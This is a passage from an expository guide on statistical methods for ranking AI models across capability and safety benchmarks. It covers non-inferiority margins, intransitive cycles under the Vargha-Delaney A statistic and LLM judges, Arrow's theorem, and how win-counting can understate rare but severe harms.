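Every additional benchmark also gives a model another chance to fail. A model that is truly equal to its rival on three independent benchmarks, with an 80% chance of passing each, passes all three only 51% of the time. But the first condition doesn't need a correction for multiple tests, because a model that is really worse on one benchmark still has to pass the test on that benchmark. The second condition does, because a lucky result on any benchmark would satisfy it. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials,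 explains that with a single outcome, researchers can test for non-inferiority and then for superiority on the same interval without correction. *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials* reports a US Food and Drug Administration warning that this doesn't simply carry over to several treatments or outcomes.

Margins also bring back some of the judgement that Pareto dominance was meant to avoid. The evaluator has to decide how many extra harmful answers are negligible, though not how many minutes of task length are worth one harmful answer. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than a round number. Small shortfalls can also add up over a series of comparisons, and tie bands of any kind can produce cycles in which model A beats B,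 B beats C and C beats A.

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a margin can report the smallest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this for the area under the ROC curve, which is the same quantity as A. For J, the smallest margin would be about 1.8 points with 500 items and about 1.5 points with 1,000. A hospital and a game developer could then reach different conclusions about whether J is safe enough to rank above H.

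## When do the comparisons run in a circle?

The comparisons form a cycle when model X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. No ranking of the three models can agree with all three comparisons.

Ordinary Pareto dominance never produces a cycle, because each model has one fixed score per benchmark and numbers can always be ordered. Cycles become possible when an evaluator replaces the scores with the Vargha-Delaney statistic A, averages A over several benchmarks, or uses a tie band to count small differences as ties.

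### Cycles within one benchmark

Suppose a judge rates three answers from each of three models, and higher is better.

| Model | Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 |

X beats Y in five of the nine pairings, because its 9 beats all three of Y's ratings and its 2 and 4 each beat Y's 1. Y also beats Z in five of nine, and Z beats X in five of nine. Each A is 5/9, or 0.56, which is at the usual cut-off for a small effect. All three models have the same mean, and Y has the highest median even though it loses to X.

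The comparisons can run in a circle even when the models have different mean scores. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (Demler and Demler, 2023) gives an example that would fit a five-point rating scale. One model gets a 4 on 60% of its answers and a 1 on the rest, a second gets a 5 on 30% and a 2 on the rest, and a third always gets a 3. The second beats the first with an A of 0.58, and the third beats the second with 0.70. But the first beats the third with 0.60, even though the first has the lowest mean (2.8) and the third has the highest (3.0).

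*Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2016) credits Steinhaus and Trybuła with first describing such cycles in 1959. The statistician Bradley Efron later invented a set of four dice in which each die beats the next two-thirds of the time, and the last beats the first just as often. To see how unusual such dice are, Conrey and colleagues generated random ones. Among 50-sided dice with faces from 1 to 50 and equal totals, 24% of random trios formed a cycle. When the totals could differ, only 0.3% did. A die is a list of numbers, much like a model's ratings on a benchmark, so the experiment suggests that cycles are mainly a risk for models with nearly equal averages. Even then they may be rare, since 1.3% of trios of 20-sided dice formed a cycle when the totals were equal but the faces had no upper limit.

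Some kinds of scores can't produce a cycle. For pass/fail items, A depends only on the difference between two pass rates, so the comparisons follow the order of the pass rates. Demler and Demler prove that cycles are also impossible when every model's scores follow a normal distribution, whatever their spreads, or any other symmetric distribution. The same is true if the distributions differ only by a shift. Since A doesn't change when scores are converted to logarithms, times whose logarithms are normally distributed can't produce a cycle either.

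Whether the comparisons run in a circle also depends on what counts as one observation. The average rating over a long run is roughly normally distributed, whatever the distribution of single ratings. If each observation is such an average, A ranks the models by their means, and the cycle in the five-point example disappears.

### How strong a cycle can be

In a cycle of three models with independent scores, the three values of A can't all be large. Call them x, y and z, with x the smallest and all three above 0.5. By a result of Trybuła's, which Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020) restate in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, such a cycle can exist exactly when

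x + yz ≤ 1

If all three are equal, this becomes x + x² ≤ 1, so x is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or 0.618. For a cycle of n models, the weakest link can be no stronger than

1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(n + 2)))

| Models in the cycle | Highest possible A for the weakest link |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.692 |
| 6 | 0.707 |
| 7 | 0.717 |
| No limit on length | approaches 0.75 |

Efron's dice reach the limit for a cycle of four. Rooney (2025), in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, shows that for any fraction above 1/2 and up to the limit, some set of dice forms a cycle with exactly that A on every link. The limits still hold when there are ties, because counting each tie as half a win has the same effect on A as adding a tiny random number to every score.

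The conventional cut-offs were not designed to prevent cycles, but because of these limits they can rule out short ones. If an evaluator counts only medium effects or larger (0.64 or more) as wins, a cycle on a single benchmark needs at least four models. If only large effects count (0.71 or more), it needs at least seven. A cut-off of 0.75 rules out cycles of any length.

A model that beats another nine times in ten can still be part of a cycle if the other two comparisons are close. For example, values of 0.90, 0.54 and 0.51 satisfy Trybuła's condition. But if X beats Y and Y beats Z with an A of at least 0.707 each, the product of those two values is at least 0.5, so Z can't beat X.

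All this assumes that the models' scores are independent, as they are for the ordinary, unpaired A. A paired comparison allows stronger cycles.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y on items 1 and 3, Y beats Z on items 1 and 2, and Z beats X on items 2 and 3. The paired A is 0.67 for each of these comparisons, which is a medium effect, while the unpaired A is 0.5. *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) describes the same pattern in elections where a third of the voters hold each of the three rankings.

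With n models and n items rotated in this way, every link has a paired A of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four models and 0.9 for ten. No cycle of n models can have a higher value on every link, because each item must produce at least one loss around the cycle unless all the models tie, so the n comparisons yield at most n − 1 wins. Since this limit approaches 1 as n grows, no cut-off below 1 rules out cycles in paired comparisons, except on pass/fail items, where the paired and unpaired values are the same.

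Demler and Demler found a cycle in data from a clinical trial with 25,871 participants in four groups. They compared the groups by time to death using the win ratio, which is A/(1 − A) when there are no ties. The first group beat the second with a win ratio of 1.0005, the second beat the third with 1.0105, the third beat the fourth with 1.0346, and the fourth beat the first with 1.0230. These ratios correspond to values of A from 0.5001 to 0.5085. With about 6,470 people per group, the standard error of each A would be about 0.005 even if every participant's survival time were known, so chance could easily have produced this cycle. The comparisons for heart attacks, where the largest A was 0.59, formed no cycle.

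### Why no single score can stand in for A

*Characterising transitive two-sample tests* (Lumley and Gillen, 2015) shows that cycles cannot be removed by giving each model a score that always agrees with A, because no such score exists. Any two-sample test that never produces cycles in effect compares one number per sample, such as the mean or the median.

A test that compares means can't run in a circle, because numbers have an order. The blog post *A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* sketches an argument that any test without cycles also compares a one-dimensional summary of each distribution. Such a test puts all possible distributions of scores in order, and a distribution's position in that order is the summary. In any normal case, one can label the positions with real numbers.

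The exceptions are mathematical curiosities. The simplest is a test that compares lower quartiles and uses upper quartiles only to break ties. It never cycles, but you can't reproduce its order by giving every possible score distribution a single real number.

Because A can produce cycles, no single number per model can agree with it in every case, however much data there is. Lumley writes in *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test* that the Mann-Whitney test avoids cycles within a family of distributions where, for any two, one stochastically dominates the other. Such families are narrow, because the distributions must line up along a single dimension.

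Statisticians disagree about how to treat cycles. Lumley and Gillen would avoid tests that can cycle wherever a cycle would cause difficulties. Demler and Demler regard a cycle as useful information, a sign that no treatment is clearly best, which a comparison of means can't reveal. Someone publishing a ranking has good reason to follow Lumley and Gillen's advice, because a ranking has to put some model first. A buyer with a shortlist would benefit from knowing about the cycle. An evaluator can also keep using A for pairs and check each trio for cycles, which are rare and weak on most benchmarks.

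### Judges with circular preferences

In many evaluations, an AI judge picks the better of two answers instead of rating each one. The judge's preferences can then run in a circle on a single item, before anyone computes A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which a judge compares models' responses. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models were circular on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% in every case. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly better than chance by this measure.

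When Xu and colleagues averaged the preferences over all instructions, no three of the 20 models they compared still formed a cycle, although a few triples did when the judge saw each pair in only one random order. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat a fixed baseline model. This can't produce a cycle because each model gets a single number, but changing the baseline changed the ranking. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

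Newer judge models still produce circular preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences about long answers, reports them in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Much of this may come from the order in which the judge sees the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Among trios in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, at most 1.7% were circular. But in the worst settings only 117 to 161 of the 800 trios met this condition, and these were presumably the easier ones.

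A judge may also apply different standards at different times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that circular choices can result from mixing several orderings, each consistent on its own. A judge that sometimes favours accuracy and sometimes brevity would behave like Usiskin's divided voters.

Testers can measure the problem from the results they already have. If n models have all met one another without ties, and model i beat sᵢ of them, the number of circular trios is

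T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

If five models win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons, T = 10 − 8 = 2. The "coefficient of consistency" is 1 minus T divided by its largest possible value, which is 5 for five models, so here it is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used this coefficient to check three small language models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. The share of circular trios stayed roughly constant as the list grew. If each case had a fixed urgency and the judge made only random errors, that share should have shrunk, because most pairs in a long list are far apart.

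An evaluator should check reliability as well as consistency, because the most consistent model may not be the most reliable. In the same study, the Llama model had the fewest circular trios on all four datasets, but the Qwen model's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the procedure.

### Averaging over benchmarks

Even if no single benchmark has a cycle, averaging A over several can create one. Suppose three models' scores are normally distributed on three benchmarks, always with a standard deviation of 1, and have these means:

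| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

X is slightly better than Y on benchmarks 1 and 3, with an A of 0.625 on each, and clearly worse on benchmark 2, with 0.262. The average is 0.504, so X beats Y. By the same calculation, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

This cycle is very small, but it grows if each observation is the average of a whole run. With 100 answers per run, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, so X beats Y almost every time on two benchmarks and loses almost every time on the third, and the average A rises to 0.67. With long runs, averaging A amounts to a majority vote among the benchmarks. If every benchmark instead consists of single pass/fail items, the average A depends only on the difference between the two models' average pass rates, so the comparisons can't cycle.

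The joint rule can also produce a cycle. If the benchmarks are independent, Y dominates X slightly more often than X dominates Y (10.4% of pairings against 10.2%), so the cycle runs in the opposite direction. Unlike the average, the joint rule gives more weight to one clear lead than to two narrow ones.

The Marquis de Condorcet described circular majorities in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply Arrow's theorem to benchmarks by treating the metrics as voters and the models as candidates. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule for combining the metrics' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

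- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every metric puts X above Y, so does the rule.
- No single metric always gets its way.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each metric orders those two, not on any third model.

Majority voting fails the second condition when it produces a cycle, and the per-benchmark rule fails it because it leaves some pairs unranked. Average ranks fail the last condition. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it does not apply to averaging the scores themselves, though averaging them requires a common scale.

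### How often majorities cycle on a real benchmark

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles in HELM's results for MMLU, which cover 23 older models and 57 subjects. On formal logic, for example, three metrics ranked three models as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
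| Length of output | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is less alarming than it sounds because they searched every trio of models on every trio of metrics drawn from a set of six, which can mean more than 35,000 combinations per subject.

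A second analysis tested majority voting on 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subject, drawn from 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 93.7% of them, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same size. However, four of the six metrics were nearly identical measures of accuracy, and the result depended heavily on the mix of metrics.

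| Three metrics | Majority ranking without cycles |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

A suite that mixes capability with several kinds of safety is probably most like the last row, because its benchmarks measure different things. Cycles also become more likely as more models are compared. With three metrics, the share of consistent rankings fell from 98% for sets of three models to 94% for sets of five and 80% for sets of nine.

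Average ranks avoid cycles but make the order of two models depend on a third. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, Opus dropped below both. Llama-2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Opus's rank for speed by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

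The theorem demands a rule that works for every combination of rankings, and real metrics are not that varied. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns that rule out majority cycles (the first two require an odd number of metrics):

- The rankings are single-peaked. The models can stand in a line such that each metric has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it. For three models, this means that some model is never last. In the formal logic example, each model is last once.
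- The rankings are group-separable. Any set of models splits into two groups, one of which every metric places entirely above the other, and the same is true within each group.
- The metrics nearly agree, with any two of them differing on at most one pair of models.

They turn this into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Convert each metric into a ranking and check for the three patterns. If one holds, use the majority ranking.
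2. If none does, check the majority results directly. They may still be free of cycles.
3. If there is a cycle, check whether one model nevertheless beats all the others.
4. If not, find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Publish that group as a shortlist, along with the conflicting results inside it, and choose according to the needs of the application.
5. Test how far the outcome changes with different questions or slightly different measurements.

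The procedure was tried on MMLU, using accuracy, time and length as metrics. It was also tried on two collections of datasets for simpler machine learning methods, PMLB (accuracy and two kinds of robustness) and OpenML (accuracy and two running times).

| | Cases | A pattern holds | Ranking without cycles | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4,731 | 3,081 | 3,825 | 3,965 |
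| PMLB | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 |

On OpenML, the fourth step shortened the list in 18 of the 19 remaining cases, so a winner is much easier to find than a full ranking. The winner is also more stable. When the researchers resampled the MMLU questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples, while the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

The procedure works equally well if a benchmark counts as a vote for X over Y when X's A against Y is above 0.5, provided that the comparisons within each benchmark don't run in a circle. But a majority can outvote a safety benchmark. With two capability tests and one safety test, a more capable model would rank first however badly it behaved, whereas Pareto dominance wouldn't rank it above a safer model.

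### Tie bands

Without a tie band, the per-benchmark rule is almost immune to cycles. Suppose it ranked X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Then on every benchmark

A(X, Y) ≥ 0.5, A(Y, Z) ≥ 0.5 and A(Z, X) ≥ 0.5

If the comparisons on a benchmark contain no cycles, the first two inequalities imply that X does at least as well as Z. The third says that Z does at least as well as X, so the two tie exactly. The same argument applies to the other two pairs. So on every benchmark, the three models either tie exactly or form a cycle within that benchmark, with at least one win and no losses. A single pass/fail benchmark on which the three pass rates are not all equal makes an overall cycle impossible.

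A tie band removes this protection. The three models with rotated means are an example if a difference counts only when A is at least 0.71 or at most 0.29.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Z | **0.74** | 0.38 | 0.38 | X above Z |
| Z against Y | 0.38 | 0.38 | **0.74** | Z above Y |
| Y against X | 0.38 | **0.74** | 0.38 | Y above X |

Each model is clearly better than one rival on a single benchmark and slightly worse than that rival on the other two, where the differences fall inside the band and count as ties. The dominance relation therefore has a cycle, even though no single benchmark does. This can happen because ties inside the band aren't transitive. On benchmark 1, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X beats Z.

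A narrower band doesn't solve the problem. With a cut-off of 0.71, gaps of up to 0.78 standard deviations don't count, so any gap between 0.39 and 0.78 is too small to count even though a gap twice its size would. Every other cut-off has a corresponding range. Non-inferiority margins and significance tests, including PerfArena's rule, create the same risk because they let small or uncertain deficits pass.

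A cycle also makes it impossible to sort all the models into fronts. If X, Y and Z are the only models, each is dominated by another, so the first front is empty and the sorting can't begin.

An evaluator can prevent this by using the band only for wins. X then ranks above Z only if its A is at least 0.5 on every benchmark and at least 0.71 on at least one. The proof above still applies, and in the example all three pairs stay unranked. But an A of 0.499 on a single benchmark, which may be pure noise, blocks a ranking.

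Rounding each model's average score to fixed steps also prevents cycles, because rounded scores are plain numbers. But two almost equal scores can round to different values, and the comparison no longer uses A. An evaluator who needs the full band can instead look for cycles before sorting, put all the models in a cycle on the same level, and list the conflicting comparisons beside them.

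## What is lost when the size of a difference is ignored?

The A statistic uses only which of two results is better, so it needs no common unit, but it also doesn't reflect the size of the difference. If one model scores 80 on every run of a benchmark, A is 1 whether its rival scores 79.9 on every run or 40 on every run.

### Small leads that always win

Software engineers compared two programs that generate test data for databases. The programs took 0.47 and 0.55 seconds on average for a small database design, and 4.9 and 48 seconds for a large one. Both differences count as "large" by the usual cut-offs for the Vargha-Delaney statistic, although no user would notice the 0.08-second difference.

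*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms that learn by trial and error using the average of A over many tasks, which it calls the "probability of improvement". Agarwal and colleagues point out that this average doesn't distinguish an algorithm that improves every task by 1% from one that improves every task by 100%. They use it to judge how reliable an improvement is, and recommend other measures for its size. Many of the published improvements they checked were only 50–70% likely. The probability of improvement is still in use, for example in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026).

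In a ranking, a tiny but consistent lead can count as much as a huge one. Suppose one model is better by 0.1 point in every run of one benchmark, and its rival is better by 40 points in every run of another. Each model has an A of 1 on one benchmark and 0 on the other, so the per-benchmark rule leaves them unranked and the joint value is zero. A tie band on A doesn't help, because an A of 1 lies outside any band. Only a margin on the scores would make the 0.1-point lead count as a tie.

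### A rare but severe failure

On safety benchmarks, ignoring the size of a difference can rank the more harmful model first. Suppose model X causes no harm in 99% of trials and a harm of 1,000 in the other 1%, while model Y always causes a harm of 1. X does better in 99% of comparisons, so its A is 0.99, but its mean harm is 10, ten times Y's. A would be the same for any rare harm greater than 1, while the mean increases with the size of that harm.

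| Harm of X's rare failure | X's mean harm | Y's mean harm | X's A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 |

More generally, changing a model's results in 1% of trials can't change its A by more than 0.01, however extreme the new results are.

The same pattern can occur on capability benchmarks. If X scores 71 in nine runs out of ten and 20 in the tenth, and Y always scores 70, X has an A of 0.9 against Y but a lower mean (65.9). A model can therefore have the better mean on every benchmark in a suite and still be dominated under the per-benchmark rule. The joint rule would also rank X first, since X dominates Y in about 89% of pairings on these two benchmarks (0.99 × 0.9).

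Averaging more trials into each observation can reverse the result. If each observation is the average harm over 100 trials, X beats Y only when all 100 trials go well, which happens 37% of the time. Y is ahead whenever each observation averages at least 69 trials. As with ratings, though, averaging makes A depend on the scale again.

There is some evidence that counting wins can overrate a risky language model. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, ranked 12 models by how well they followed instructions, using eight automatic metrics on about 5,000 examples. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a measure used on leaderboards such as HELM, but close to last in all their other rankings. They attribute this to the mean win rate counting wins without regard to how bad the worst results are.

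### When A and the mean must agree

If one model stochastically dominates another, meaning that it scores above any given threshold at least as often, A and the mean can't rank the two models in opposite orders. Van der Laag and colleagues give an equivalent definition: one model dominates another if its mean is at least as high under every scale that never gives a better result a lower number. With two samples of equal size, one can check for dominance by sorting both. The dominating model's worst result must be at least as good as the other's worst, its second worst at least as good as the other's second worst, and so on.

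It follows that the dominating model also has an A of at least ½. Let S be a random result from that model and T an independent one from its rival, with higher scores better. Give each possible score s the value

f(s) = P(T < s) + ½ P(T = s)

f(s) is the share of the rival's results that are lower than s, with ties counted as half. It never falls as s rises, so by the definition above the mean of f(S) is at least the mean of f(T). The mean of f(S) is A, and the mean of f(T) is ½ because it is the rival's A against an independent copy of itself, so A ≥ ½.

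The proof does not cover the paired A, because paired results aren't independent. In the earlier example, three models had ratings of 1, 2 and 3, rotated across three items. All the models had the same set of ratings, so each dominated the others in this weak sense, yet every paired A was 0.67 or 0.33.

For pass/fail items, the model with the higher pass rate always stochastically dominates, so A and the mean rank the models the same way. The rankings also match when both models' scores are normally distributed, even if the spreads differ and neither model dominates. The difference between a random result from each model is then symmetric around the gap in means, so the model with the higher mean scores higher more often. Rare, severe failures skew a distribution, and A can then rank the model with the lower mean first.

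The converse is false, because an A above ½ doesn't imply stochastic dominance, even together with a better mean. X is less likely than Y to cause any harm (1% against 100%), but more likely to cause a harm above 1 (1% against 0%), so neither dominates. If X's rare failure had a harm of 50, X would have the better mean as well as an A of 0.99, but a scale that counted the same failure as 1,000 would give Y the better mean.

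How often one model dominates another depends on the test. Agarwal and colleagues report that dominance is rare on suites with many tasks. On a set of Atari games, for example, the algorithm IQN seemed better than the algorithm Rainbow at reaching twice the human score or more, but worse at reaching lower thresholds. Dominance can be clearer when models differ greatly in safety. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded how much damage four models did when attackers tried to misuse their access to software tools. Without added defence, three of the models stayed at the lowest severity level in every episode, so they dominated the fourth, GPT-4o mini, which reached level 4 in 60% of episodes and level 6 in 2%. The test covered only one suite and one family of attacks.

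### Transforming the scores first

In 2015, software engineering researchers warned that their field was starting to use A out of habit, which could threaten the validity of its findings. They advised transforming the data in a way that suits the problem before computing A.

A stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, so a useful transformation typically merges results whose differences don't matter. Suppose one model answers in 0.41, 0.43 and 0.44 seconds and another in 0.46, 0.47 and 0.49. The faster model has an A of 1. If users can't notice differences of less than a tenth of a second, one can round the times down to tenths of a second. All six become 0.4, and A falls to 0.5.

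Truncating times to tenths of a second separates 0.49 from 0.51, though, and treats 0.41 and 0.49 as equal. Another option is to keep the original times and count any two that differ by less than 0.1 seconds as a tie. Software engineers did this when they compared a standard method of evaluating database tests with a faster one. Ignoring these small differences did not change their conclusions, which suggests that the speed advantage did not come only from many trivial differences.

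The choice of transformation can also decide which model ranks first in the safety example. If an evaluator considers a harm of 1 negligible and merges it with no harm, X and Y tie in 99% of comparisons and Y wins the rest, so Y ranks first with an A of 0.505. If the evaluator merges only the harms of 1 and above, X's failures tie with Y's results instead of losing to them, and X's A rises to 0.995. The evaluator must therefore decide which harms matter when transforming the data, but A still doesn't reflect how much they matter. Y's lead of 0.005 would be the same if the rare failure were a thousand times worse, and most tie bands would treat that lead as a tie.

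### Does A avoid choosing a scale?

In the blog post *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test*, Lumley argues that rank tests' independence from any scale is a flaw, especially in health research, even though it looks like an advantage. If a treatment helps some patients and harms others, and doctors can't predict which, the decision to use it has to depend on how much better or worse patients become, as well as how many are in each group.

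The post gives the example of a treatment that raises the median medical cost, because every patient pays for it, but lowers the mean by preventing expensive complications. Suppose the treatment costs $1,000 and prevents a complication that costs $50,000 and affects 5% of patients. Going without treatment is cheaper for 95% of patients, so it has an A of 0.95. But it costs $2,500 per patient on average, so an insurer that relied on A would pay two and a half times as much as necessary.

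Unlike money, harm from an AI model usually has no agreed scale, so any magnitude given to it is an assumption. The "1,000" in the example of X and Y is someone's judgment that the rare failure is a thousand times as bad as the common one. If they had said 50 times, X would have had the better mean. Even equal differences in a physical unit may not matter equally. Lumley notes that a 10 mmHg difference in blood pressure doesn't mean the same thing at different starting points.

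This is a good reason not to trust a single set of harm scores, but it doesn't make A neutral. For example, two models might have failures that are either mild or severe.

| | No harm | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 97.7% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Model W | 94.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

V's A against W is 0.514, so the per-benchmark rule puts V ahead on this benchmark. As the proof above shows, A is the mean of V's results on the scale f, which scores each outcome by the share of W's results that it beats. No harm scores 0.5255, mild harm 0.026 and severe harm 0.0005. Compared with no harm, mild harm lowers the score by 0.4995 and severe harm lowers it by 0.525. A severe failure therefore counts as only 1.05 times as bad as a mild one (or 1.02 times, if V's results supply the scale instead). Few people would choose that ratio, and it changes with the models being compared.

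The evaluator can instead ask how much worse a severe failure would have to be for the verdict to change. If it is r times as bad as a mild one, V has the lower mean harm when

r < (W's mild rate − V's mild rate) / (V's severe rate − W's severe rate) = (5.0 − 2.0) / (0.3 − 0.1) = 15

Two people can agree on W even if one thinks a severe failure is 100 times as bad as a mild one and the other thinks it is 1,000 times as bad. For X and Y, the break-even ratio is 100. Readers can use a published break-even ratio to see which disagreements affect the choice, although it doesn't resolve them.

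### Putting severity back into the comparison

The simplest fix is to report the difference in mean scores beside A. *Chapter 2 Effect size*, from an online statistics guide, recommends reporting effects in their original units when those units are meaningful, as seconds are. Readers can then distinguish a consistent lead of 0.1 points from one of 40 points. An evaluator can also require a model to be at least as good on both A and the mean before ranking it higher on a benchmark, which would leave X and Y unranked. Using the mean works for times and pass rates, but the mean of a judge's ratings depends on how the judge's scale is numbered.

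Severity bands only need to be ranked from least to most severe. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared prompts and responses that people had labelled safe, low, medium or high in severity. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%. Labelling each one only as harmful or safe would hide many of these changes. When *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* tested tool-using models, a filter on the available tools cut the rate of successful attacks to zero, but one episode (2%) still reached severity level 4 because the attack took another route.

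Computing A on the bands makes little use of this information. The filtered system would have an A of 0.49 against a system with no harmful episodes, whether its single harmful episode reached level 4 or level 6. A better method is to compare how often each model reaches each band or a worse one, treating every threshold as a separate criterion.

| Share of trials with | V | W | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
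| Mild harm or worse | 2.3% | 5.1% | V |
| Severe harm | 0.3% | 0.1% | W |

Neither model is at least as good as the other at both thresholds, so the pair stays unranked. Applying Pareto dominance to the thresholds is the same as requiring stochastic dominance on the bands. A model that dominates another has the better mean whatever numbers are assigned to the bands, as long as the numbers follow the order of severity. The drawbacks are that more pairs stay unranked and that the most severe band, which matters most, has the least data.

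Tail measures use the size of the worst results. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, takes the mean risk over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety comparison. X's worst 5% of trials consist of the 1% with a harm of 1,000 and another 4% with none, so their mean is 200. The mean for Y's worst 5% is 1. If an evaluator added this mean as a criterion alongside A, X could no longer dominate Y. The mean depends on the harm scale, however, and the logarithmic measure of risk that *SHARP* averages is one of many possible scales.

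One can also avoid choosing 5% by comparing two models' averages over their worst results at every percentage. If one model's average is at least as good as the other's at every percentage, it has "second-order" stochastic dominance over the other. Nitsure and colleagues explain that every risk-averse person would then prefer that model. A person is risk-averse if each further unit of harm matters to them at least as much as the one before.

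| Mean harm over | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| The worst 1% of trials | 1,000 | 1 |
| The worst 50% | 20 | 1 |
| All trials | 10 | 1 |

Y is better at every percentage, so it has second-order dominance over X even though its A is only 0.01. If the rare failure had a harm of 50 instead, X would have the lower mean over all trials, and neither model would dominate.

Nitsure and colleagues built a ranking method on this idea, relaxing the strict condition so that the method can order every pair. On the instruction-following data, its ranking agreed fairly well with one based on ChatGPT's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75), while the ranking by mean win rate did not. But the ChatGPT ranking also used second-order dominance and so already gave weight to bad results, which weakens this support for the method. When they ranked five models by the toxicity of their text, the first-order and second-order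 rankings agreed with few exceptions, so giving more weight to bad results doesn't always change the order.

No tail measure can include a failure that never occurred during testing. If X fails in 1% of trials, a test of 100 trials has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and X would then look harmless. With 300 trials, the chance is still 5%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate how likely a model is to produce harmful outputs, which would help most with rare failures.

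### Minimum requirements before ranking

An evaluator can also set a minimum safety requirement and rank only the models that meet it. If the limit is one severe failure in 500 trials (0.2%), V is excluded at 0.3% and W remains at 0.1%. V's lead in capability can't make up for its failure rate, although it could under the joint rule. The requirement has to apply to a model's own results rather than its A, since even a dangerous model can have a high A against a worse one.

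The optimality gap, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, is a milder version of the same idea. It measures how far an algorithm falls below a minimum score, such as human performance, and ignores any amount above it. Using it changed the order of some algorithms on the Atari games. Newer algorithms had typically improved on average relative to humans, but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level. The gap is an average over games, though, so smaller shortfalls elsewhere can offset a large shortfall on one game, which a strict requirement on each safety benchmark doesn't allow.

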